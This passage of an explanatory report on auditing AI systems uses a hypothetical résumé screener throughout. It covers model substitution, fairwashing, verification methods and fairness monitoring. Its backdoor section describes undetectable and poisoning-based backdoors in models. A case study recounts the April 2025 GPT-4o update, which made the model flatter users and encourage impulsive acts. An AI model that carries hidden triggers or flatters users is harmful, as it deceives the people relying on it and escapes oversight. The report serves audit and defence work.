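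Live use can also distort the outcome data. The study's definition of sepsis required orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a doctor to place those orders, which could make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

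### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Unlike Rotterdam, Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, for bias before using it. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or age. If an application scored above 0.56, the city sent it for investigation. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

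The table combines results from Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model and group totals supplied by the city, with results from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

| What the city tested | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model, on applications from 2021–22 | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
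| Adjusted model, before live use | Men, with almost no gap by nationality |
| Adjusted model, on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023 | Women, by 22%, and Dutch nationals |

The adjustment weighted training cases according to the applicant's nationality and whether the case had needed investigation. It closed the gap it was meant to close but widened a gap the city had not checked, between full-time parents and other applicants.

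In live use, the model also flagged more people than the city intended. More than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low. Raising it would have reduced investigations but not necessarily removed the new bias.

The city's account is more favourable than that of Lighthouse Reports. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appears to have performed better than the old process, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was barely more likely than the old process to pick out cases that needed investigation.

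The two accounts of bias can be reconciled. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The pilot may therefore have been too small to establish that the bias had reversed. But the city could not conclude from it that the model was fair either, and the official in charge stopped the pilot in November 2023.

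When the pilot stopped, the decision went back to caseworkers, whose own mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. An auditor planning such a test should keep a random share of cases under the old process.

### How people use the scores

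Many organisations answer concerns about a model by saying that a person makes the final decision. That person may follow the model's score too readily, ignore it, or overrule it more often for some groups than for others. Selbst and colleagues note that judges do not consistently follow the risk scores they receive before trial. A developer may therefore promise that racial disparity will stay below some limit at given thresholds and be wrong, because judges in effect apply different thresholds.

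Suppose the screener passes 40% of men and 40% of women. Recruiters then reinstate 25% of the rejected men but only 5% of the rejected women. The final rates are 55% for men and 43% for women, and the impact ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.78.

Davis and colleagues cite two audits of child-protection tools that examined this part of the process. Gerchick and colleagues (2023) studied a US tool whose scores workers could accept or override. Moreau and colleagues (2024) examined how social workers adjusted or kept their own risk ratings in relation to an algorithm's.

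To check for this at the retail chain, the auditor needs a log with the score, the recruiter's decision and the time of each. Comparing override rates by group shows whether recruiters widen or narrow the gap. To learn whether the score influences recruiters, the chain could hide it for a random sample of applicants and compare those decisions with the rest.

### When a system produces its own evidence

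A system's decisions can shape the data that people later use to judge it. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) describes this problem in predictive policing. If an algorithm sends more officers to areas with many arrests for minor offences, those officers are likely to make even more of these arrests there. Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated such a feedback loop in a 2016 simulation based on drug crime records from Oakland, California.

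Two hypothetical districts have equal amounts of crime, but past patrols led to 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. If the police divide patrols in proportion to arrests, and arrests depend on patrols, the next month again brings 60 and 40. The forecast looks perfectly accurate, and the false difference in crime between the districts never disappears. If the police instead send every extra patrol to the district with more arrests, the difference grows.

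The auditor needs data that the system did not help create, such as a survey of crime victims or arrests from randomly assigned patrols, because more data from the same process won't reveal the error. For the résumé screener, the chain could interview a small random sample of rejected applicants.

### Are system audits too broad to standardise?

The review by Davis and colleagues gives critics of system audits plenty of support. The 58 documents it covered described more than 28 audit approaches and 33 qualities to assess, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Vadlamani and colleagues add that no good benchmarks exist for how people and AI systems work together. If every auditor picks different parts and measures, buyers can't compare the results.

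Aviation shows that broad audits can follow a standard. Aircraft makers must have independent auditors check the integration of hardware and software under recognised rules. These auditors test the whole system for system-level faults. But aircraft have a much narrower purpose than a language model that thousands of companies use in different ways, so AI auditors can't simply copy aviation's rules.

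Gursoy and Kakadiaris propose a common checklist of 56 criteria, which they drew from published research and improved with a group of experts. Its rows cover data, model, code and system, and its columns cover development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. A checklist like this can lead auditors to ask the same questions, but a hospital and a retail chain would still need different pass marks.

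The objection therefore applies to fixed tests but not to procedure. A regulator could require every auditor to supply a system map, at least one end-to-end test and a list of exclusions, and leave the measures and limits to rules for each field. The results would still be less comparable than those from a uniform test of the model alone, but that test would answer a narrower question.

### Setting the boundary

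The auditor should start from the outcome that matters to the people affected and work backwards. Dwork and Ilvento point out that for a student, this may be admission to at least one college with enough financial aid, rather than any single college's decision. For the retail chain, it could be an invitation to interview. The audit would then cover the process from the upload page to the recruiter's decision, including the vendor's products in between.

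An end-to-end test shows whether the system fails, and component tests help locate the fault. Suppose the auditor prepares 400 résumés, each in a one-column and a two-column version, and uploads them to a copy of the live system. If 50% of the one-column versions pass but only 35% of the two-column versions do, the system has a fault. The auditor then feeds clean text from both versions directly into the scoring model. If the gap disappears, the parser is the likely cause. If it remains, the auditor should look for differences in the text itself. Recruiters can review a smaller sample, mixed in with their ordinary work if the chain agrees.

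Some parts will stay outside the boundary because of cost or lack of access. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of the hiring company Pymetrics by Wilson and colleagues (2021), who limited their work to one product and stressed the importance of knowing what they were not auditing. A report should give the reason for each exclusion and the conclusion it prevents. For the retail chain, it might list these:

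- *Job advertisements.* The advertising platform refused access, so the audit can't show whether men and women were equally likely to hear about the jobs.
- *The language model's training data.* The supplier would not share it, so the audit can't rule out a planted backdoor.
- *Interviews.* They fall after the outcome under test, so a fair rate of invitations doesn't establish fair hiring.
- *Stores that use another threshold.* The chain supplied records only for stores using 0.60, so the results don't apply to the others.

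## Checking that the evidence is genuine and keeping it confidential

The vendor and the retail chain supply nearly all the evidence in the screener's audit, and both want a good result. Either could hand over a better model than the one in use, leave out awkward records, or give false reasons for rejections. Deeper access makes cheating harder but puts trade secrets, security and applicants' personal data at risk. A few techniques let an auditor check a fact about a file without taking a copy, which helps with both problems.

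### How a company can mislead an auditor

Model substitution means running a different model from the one the company claims to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes providers that might substitute a smaller model or a quantised one, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. The usual motive is to cut costs, but the screener's vendor also has a motive to mislead the auditor. It could show the auditor the candidate model with a 7-point gap and keep selling the one with a 15-point gap.

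Sending only favorable data is even easier. If the chain sends only the months in which the gap was small, the result will be wrong even though every record is real. The auditor should pick the months, draw the sample, and compare the number of records with a count that the chain did not prepare for the audit, such as the number of confirmation emails sent. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.

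Fairwashing means giving people the false impression that a model respects ethical values. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) coined the term and introduced LaundryML, a program that searches for short lists of rules that closely imitate an unfair model but look fairer. Such a list can look fair while disagreeing with the model on surprisingly few decisions. In the earlier month of applications, the screener passed 300 of 600 men and 140 of 400 women. A list of rules that passed 60 of the rejected women and otherwise matched the screener's decisions would select 50% of each group and agree with the screener on 94% of applicants.

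An auditor who receives such an explanation should therefore look at the cases where it disagrees with the model. Here, all 60 of those cases are women. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that misleading explanations can also hold up on people they were not built for and can transfer from one model to another, so they are likely to be difficult to detect. An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring the gap using the screener's own decisions, provided those decisions are genuine. In the falsified-answer experiment by Goyal and colleagues, yes-or-no decisions alone gave no sign of cheating.

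### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 language models and promoted their position on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The version Meta entered ranked second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the publicly downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

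LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The entered version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to please human voters, and that LMArena was changing its rules. Meta had partly disclosed the difference in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, by crediting the score to "an experimental chat version". But a developer who chose the downloadable model because of its ranking would still have been relying on a test of a different version.

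The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality because, according to The Decoder, many models had nearly equal scores. Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

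Private testing can also inflate a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private models on the leaderboard in the month before the release. If all 27 were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. An auditor who gets a leaderboard result should ask how many versions the developer entered and which one it released.

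### Testing which model a service runs

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a way to check whether a service is running the model it claims to run. The auditor collects a sample of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of that model, then tests whether both samples could have come from the same model.

Simple versions of this check are easy to defeat. Cai and colleagues found that asking a model what it was often produced a false answer if the model had been instructed to claim another identity. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling quantised models from the originals. A statistical comparison of answers also failed when the provider substituted a quantised model for only 20% of requests. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

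Checking which model a service is running is harder because honest services run the same model with different settings. Cai and colleagues tested services with randomness turned off, and none gave exactly the same answers as a local copy across 100 prompts. When a service supplies token probabilities, they are much better evidence than text, but the provider can stop supplying them.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that needs only text and allows for honest differences in settings.

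1. Send 200 different prompts to the service and collect one answer to each.
2. Run a copy of the claimed model and calculate how surprising it finds each answer.
3. Adjust the copy's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until the 200 surprise scores centre on zero. This absorbs most of the effect of a service's usual settings, which shift all the answers together.
4. Count the answers that remain very surprising, and compare the count with the highest one that honest settings would normally produce.

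The surprise score for an answer is:

z = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ √(expected variance of surprisal)

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. Each term in the formula is a total over the whole answer. The test counts answers with z above 3.

The test's highest false alarm rate across 26 honest services was 6.9%. When a cheaper or older model wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier methods, adjusted for the same range of honest settings, caught none of the main substitutes at that rate. An audit cost less than $0.16 in charges from the service and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

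However, the method performed poorly in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The test never detected the substitute when it produced 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it produced 25%. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out most closed models unless the developer runs the calculation.

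*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that some unofficial resellers of access to well-known models substitute other models for the ones they advertise. The study identified 17 such resellers used across 187 research papers and tested 24 models sold by three of them. Eleven failed a check of the model's "fingerprint", its characteristic pattern of answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a matching fingerprint supports a claim about a model's identity but doesn't prove it. The findings don't extend to official services, which the study used as its baseline.

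The résumé screener is easier to check because it returns a number. The auditor can submit test résumés through the public upload page, mixed with real applications, and compare the logged scores with those from the vendor's audited copy. If the same résumé scores 0.58 in one and 0.66 in the other, the vendor has to explain why.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company could also hand over the right model with a backdoor hidden in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that an auditor without the secret key has no practical way to detect. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input to get the output they want.

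Their first result covers an auditor who can only query the model. It applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. Even if the auditor could query both the altered model and the original, they would have no feasible way to find an input on which the two differ.

The second result covers an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies only to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids. The developer can use the agreed training method and data, and tamper only with the random numbers.

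Neither result shows that any company has done this. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later researchers extended the second result to some language models, but they used a cryptographic tool that is still far from practical. Still, the theorems weaken the reassurance an auditor can give after examining a model thoroughly and finding no backdoor, because the tests may be unable to detect one.

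*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) finds that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of the training data, a defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule that triggers it. This is because training the model already amounts to learning that rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't suspect a backdoor has none.

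The code and data are not enough for an audit, because the known cryptographic backdoors enter through the random numbers or direct changes to the weights. Evidence about the training process can rule out backdoors that tests of the finished model cannot. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor could supply the random numbers, the developer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. They add that this protects a customer who is only buying computing power. It gives much less protection when the developer also designs the training method, as the screener's vendor did.

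### Tying the audit to one model and one dataset

#### Cryptographic commitments

A commitment fixes a file's contents without revealing them.

1. The vendor adds a secret random number to each file and runs the result through a hash function, which produces a short code. Changing one character of the file changes the code.
2. The vendor gives the auditor the codes for the weights, training data and software before it learns what the tests are.
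3. When the auditor later examines a file, the vendor reveals the secret number, and the auditor recalculates the code to confirm that nobody has changed the file.

Calculating the codes takes almost no computation compared with training a model. Daily commitments to the screener's logs would also stop the chain from deleting a week of unfavorable logs unnoticed. But a commitment can't show that the records are true, that the model learned from them, or that the chain uses that model, so a vendor could commit to a clean dataset that it never used.

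#### Proof of training data

Proof-of-training-data protocols are designed to show that the committed model was trained on the committed dataset. During training, the vendor saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the records, the settings and the random numbers. It commits to all of this. The auditor then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each one from the weights saved at its start, and checks that the result matches the weights saved at its end.

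Suppose the vendor divided training into 100 equal intervals and the auditor repeats 10 at random, using 10% of the original computation. If the vendor cheated in 20 intervals, the auditor has about a 90% chance of repeating at least one of them. If it cheated in only one, the chance is 10%. Missing a single interval could matter, because 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

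Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, because the order of the calculations can vary and this changes how numbers are rounded. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences, and a skilled cheat may be able to hide a change among them. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the labels are right, that the vendor obtained the data lawfully, or that it didn't train a second model in secret.

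#### Attested hardware

Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor calculates a code for the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the code with the one for the audited model.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed area slowed a language model with 8 billion parameters running on one Nvidia H100 processor. With one request at a time, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, output fell by 3%, but users waited 16% longer for the first token. These figures don't show how much a model spread over many processors would slow down.

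Attestation is the best defense against model substitution because it can cover every request, not just the auditor's sample. It requires the provider's cooperation and trust in the hardware manufacturer. It doesn't cover anything outside the sealed area, so if the screener's parser or threshold is there, it can still be changed. The signed code identifies the model that ran but doesn't show whether that model is fair.

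#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For the screener, it could work as follows.

1. The vendor commits to the model.
2. The auditor then chooses 1,560 résumés from men and 1,560 from women.
3. The vendor runs the committed model on them and produces a proof that the two selection rates differ by at most 10 points.
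4. The auditor's software checks the proof without seeing the weights or any applicant's score.

The vendor's work grows with the number of calculations in the model. Cai and colleagues describe the overhead for large language models as substantial, so the small scoring model is a much better candidate than the language model that summarises résumés. The proof covers only the stated test on the chosen résumés. It can't show that these résumés resemble next month's applications. It also can't show that the chain runs the committed model, and confirming that would need attested hardware or an inspection.

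### How much deception an audit can rule out

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of companies that build the most advanced models. The costs are their own rough estimates, and the forecasts date from January 2026.

| Level | Deception that could still escape | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
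| 2. Moderate | Long-running concealment, secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Proof of training belongs to the third level and hardware attestation to the fourth. The forecasts for both depended on heavy investment starting soon. In a first-level report, the auditor should state plainly that they took the company's word for most things.

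These sums would be far too high for one résumé screener. A commitment made before the audit, test résumés submitted through the upload page, and a sample chosen by the auditor would prevent the easiest kinds of cheating for very little money.

### Why companies limit access

Companies worry, with some reason, about trade secrets, security and personal data. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract training data, copy its abilities into a rival model or get round its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who works for several developers could carry information between them.

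While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for measuring a selection gap, but not for checking what the vendor trained the model to predict.

The usual reply is that other industries already manage this. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts that limit how they may use the information. They are formally trained in confidentiality, and in the United States they follow common standards and legal rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. Brundage and colleagues point to the test environments that regulators run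 for medical devices, where the manufacturer can't watch or influence the tests.

These precedents make a good case for confidentiality duties and controlled testing, but a weaker one for giving auditors copies of the weights. A stolen model keeps working after leaked financial accounts would have gone out of date, and suing the auditor won't recover it. It is safer to let auditors work on the model where it is already hosted.

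### Giving access without giving files away

Different kinds of evidence need different protection. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts information into four tiers, which an outside auditor could also use. The last column gives a suggested arrangement for the screener.

| Tier | Examples | Sensitivity | Possible arrangement |
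|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies | Low | Copies for the whole audit team |
| Procedural | System documentation, test methods | Moderate | Reading on a monitored laptop |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Medium to high | On-site review by named auditors |
| Technical | Weights, logs, code | Highest | A secure room, or the auditor's code run by the vendor |

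Access can also be limited in time and quantity. OpenAI let the research group Apollo Research inspect the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a fixed period and at a limited rate. METR, another evaluator, reviewed how OpenAI had tested a model for dangerous capabilities, but did not receive the model's weights. For an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR relied on interviews, written answers and a checklist. This last approach protects secrets well, but the conclusions depend heavily on the company's answers being true.

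#### Running the auditor's code

A restricted interface runs the auditor's tests on the vendor's computers, as in the search for hidden text, and returns only the agreed results. The vendor can first supply a mock model with the same format but different weights, along with data on invented applicants, so the auditor can write and debug the tests.

The two sides have to choose those results carefully. Casper and colleagues explain that a small subset of a model's weights may be harmless to share, but the products of weights and activations can let someone reconstruct it. They suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. The agreement should also specify whether applicants' results are released as individual records or group totals, and how much noise is added to the totals to protect privacy.

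The auditor also needs to keep its tests secret, because a vendor that can read them can prepare for them. Sealed hardware can both hide the tests from the vendor and hide the model's weights from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this using Nvidia H100 processors and PySyft, a tool for running code on data that the user can't see. So far they have tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

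#### Secure rooms and clean teams

Some audit work is too exploratory to do through an interface. An auditor tracing the screener's gap may need to look at one activation before deciding what to examine next. The auditor can do this in a secure room at the vendor's offices, using the full model on a computer with no outside connection. On-site inspection is routine in some dangerous industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

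Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An auditing firm could similarly keep the people who see the vendor's code away from work for the vendor's competitors. Applicants' full résumés can stay in the room while the auditor takes away only counts and anonymised examples.

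#### Terms that allow publication

Confidentiality terms can make an audit useless to the public. According to Goyal and colleagues, when investigators worked at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. That power is far too broad, because almost everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a full report for the board, senior managers and sometimes regulators, with a summarised or redacted version for everyone else. Companies should be able to correct factual errors without controlling the conclusions. Subject to any legal confidentiality rules, the retail chain's agreement could list the protected secrets in advance, such as the weights, source code and applicants' names. It could give the vendor 20 days to object, refer disputes to an independent person, and require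 the published version to mark every deletion. The list should never include the size of the selection gap, because the audit's purpose is to measure it.

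## Monitoring after deployment

An audit result describes the system that the auditor tested, with the applicants and recruiters of that time. If the auditor tests the screener in March and the report appears in June, any of these may have changed by then.

A change in the applicant population can widen the overall gap between men's and women's selection rates even if the model stays the same. Suppose the gap is 3 percentage points for office jobs and 20 for warehouse jobs, and men and women apply for each in the same proportions. If warehouse jobs attract 10% of applications, the overall gap is 4.7 points. If they attract 60%, it is 13.2 points, which is above the limit of 10.

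The model or its instructions may change after deployment. For example, the vendor may retrain the scoring model, or the chain may add a line to the language model's standing prompt.

Applicants learn which phrases raise a score and copy them. Recruiters who come to trust the ranking may stop reading the lower half of the list.

Changes in connected services can affect an AI system after deployment. For example, the website that the screener uses to check job dates may change its format. The Epic sepsis model's usefulness similarly depended on how quickly each hospital's laboratory returned blood tests.

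### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the signals the company had.

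| When | Signal | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Before release | A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Before release | Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Before release | A test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one |
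| In the two days after release | Usage data and user feedback | The model was not behaving as OpenAI intended |

OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

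The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a model trained on users' ratings will tend to score well on them. The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and OpenAI lists the same ratings among the measures it uses in such trials. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

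If an auditor had tested GPT-4o for flattery on 23 April, an update could have made the findings out of date by the weekend. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### What a monitor has to record

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists practitioners' problems with monitoring, gathered from three workshops and 87 papers. It doesn't measure how common each problem is, but several would affect the screener.

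| Record | What it allows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Recalculating selection rates and rerunning old résumés | The parser, model and recruiter's screen keep separate logs |
| Versions of the model, prompt, parser and threshold | Linking a change in results to its cause | A supplier updates its part without notice |
| True outcomes | Calculating error rates | They arrive late or not at all |
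| Group membership | Comparing groups | Few applicants state it |
| Complaints | Finding faults that nobody planned a test for | Mostly unhappy people respond to surveys |
| Recruiters' overrides | Checking whether people widen or narrow the gap | Nobody records the reason |

Every entry needs a date and an identifier that links it to the other entries. Without them, the auditor might see the gap widen in May but be unable to tell whether the vendor's new model or the chain's new prompt came first.

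### When only selected people have outcomes

The retail chain learns how well people do the job only if it hires them. In the earlier month of applications, 120 of the 140 women who passed were qualified, or 86%, compared with 80% of the men who passed. Even if the chain hired everyone who passed, the screener would therefore appear from staff records to work well for women. Those records would not include the 80 qualified women it rejected. If an update made the screener reject more women, the share of hired women who were qualified might even rise, because the women who still passed would be stronger candidates.

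To estimate how many qualified women were rejected, the chain can have recruiters assess a random tenth of rejected applicants. The sample would include 26 of the 260 rejected women, and about 8 of them should be qualified. Each of the 8 represents ten women, so the estimate is 80 qualified women rejected, and the true positive rate is 120 ÷ (120 + 80), or 60%. The sample could easily include 5 or 11 qualified women by chance, which would change the estimated rate to 71% or 52%, so the chain should combine several months of samples.

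Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply the same kind of weighting to data that an organisation gathered for another purpose. The weighting works only if everyone had some chance of entering the sample, because it cannot recover the outcomes of people whom the chain would never have interviewed.

### The trap in monthly testing

Testing one system every month raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many groups at once does. If the screener treats men and women equally, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46).

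The usual correction is to divide the 5% by 12 and test each month at about 0.42%. This keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5% but makes each test less likely to detect a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, the auditor would need about 670 applicants per group each month instead of 384, but the chain receives only 400 applications from women. The auditor also has to decide in advance how many tests to run, which is awkward for a system with no planned end date.

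### Testing by betting

Chugg and colleagues avoid this problem with a sequential test, which the auditor can check after every new result and stop at any time. The auditor in effect bets against the claim that the screener is fair. A running score, which represents the auditor's winnings, starts at 1. The auditor pairs each woman with a man by order of application and updates the score:

new score = old score × [1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)]

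A pass counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. The size of the bet, λ (lambda), lies between −1 and 1, and the auditor must choose it before seeing the pair's results. With λ fixed at 0.2, five pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Man | Woman | Multiply by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Reject | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Reject | Pass | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Pass | Reject | 1.2 | 1.15 |
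| 5 | Pass | Reject | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If the screener passes both groups at the same rate, gains and losses balance on average and the expected score stays at 1. In 100 audits of fair screeners, each of which stops if its score reaches 20, the final scores would therefore total 100 on average. If more than five audits typically reached 20, their scores alone would total more than 100. A fair screener's score therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the auditor keeps watching.

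At the screener's observed selection rates of 50% for men and 35% for women, a bet of 0.2 would take the score to 20 after about 150 pairs on average. The chain receives that many applications from women in less than two weeks.

This version tests whether the gap is exactly zero. To test a limit of 10 points, the auditor subtracts 0.10 from the difference inside the formula and keeps two scores, one for gaps that favour men and one for gaps that favour women. The auditor raises an alarm if either score reaches 40. Detecting a true gap of 15 points would then take about 1,400 pairs, or three and a half months of applications, even with the best fixed bet.

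The bet should also change over time. If a fair screener passes half of each group, a fixed bet of 0.2 would typically shrink the score to about 0.02 over 400 pairs, so a gap that opened later would take much longer to detect. Chugg and colleagues start with a bet of zero and adjust it after each pair based on the results so far.

They tested the method on credit, census and health insurance data, using models that were unfair to one group. For comparison, they repeated a standard fixed-sample test as new batches arrived. Without a correction, the repeated tests raised far too many false alarms. In the few cases where these tests detected unfairness sooner than betting, their false alarm rate was above 50%. A correction that halved the significance level with each batch made the standard test slower than betting. Betting kept false alarms within the chosen limit and was almost always the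 fastest method at a given false alarm rate.

Another experiment replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting method again did better than the corrected tests, which sometimes exceeded their intended false alarm rate because the data had changed. However, the method doesn't guarantee an alarm if a gap opens and later closes, and a score that stays near 1 doesn't prove the screener is fair.

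#### A test that can also clear a system

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) offers a test that can end in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. After each query, the test compares how well the results so far fit a gap above the limit with how well they fit a gap within it. The table shows results for one model design on two sets of income data, Adult and ACS, with a limit of 5 points and at most 4,000 queries. Logits are the model's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities.

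| Data and measure | True gap | Average queries, decisions only | Average queries, logits | Correct verdicts, decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 points | 191 | 77 | 100% |
| ACS, selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 708 | 75% |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 2,512 | 20% |

Almost all the failures were inconclusive results. When the test compared selection rates, it needed many fewer queries with access to logits, but it then measured a difference in average logits, which is not the quantity the limit applies to. When the test compared true positive rates, the result was usually inconclusive even with logits.

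A fixed-sample test got the last case right every time, but it used the same 3,362 records that defined the correct answer, so the comparison is unfair to the sequential test. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also don't guarantee the error rates of their stopping rule, which is a more serious weakness. In one setting, the rule failed a compliant model in 2 of 20 runs. Betting is therefore safer for raising an alarm, though it can't certify that a system complies.

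### Monitors that run alongside the system

#### Gaps between groups

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, use RTLola, a language for writing rules about incoming data. Their monitor matches events that concern the same person, updates each group's counts and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a limit. Early results would cause false alarms, so the monitor mixes them with an assumed rate:

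estimated rate = (number passed + assumed rate × weight) ÷ (number of applicants + weight)

If the screener rejects the first two women, their observed selection rate is 0%. If an assumed rate of 50% is given the weight of 24 applicants, the estimate is 12 ÷ 26, or 46%. As more women apply, the assumption affects the estimate less.

With a limit of 10 points, the monitor raised constant alarms from about the 85th time point for a simulated hiring system that accepted 50% of men and 20% of women. It raised none for a system that accepted half of each group. But unlike betting, the formula doesn't cap the false alarm rate, so the settings matter. Baumeister and colleagues compared two ways of allocating university seminar places, one random and one designed to equalise acceptance rates. Random allocation set off 187 times as many alarms as the equalising method with a weight of 80, but only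 about 6 times as many with a weight of 30. They recommend choosing the settings by running simulations with the expected number of applicants.

The monitor ran faster than two database programs that did the same job. One of them, SQLite, took more than 100 seconds to process 500 applicants for a measure that compared groups within each seminar.

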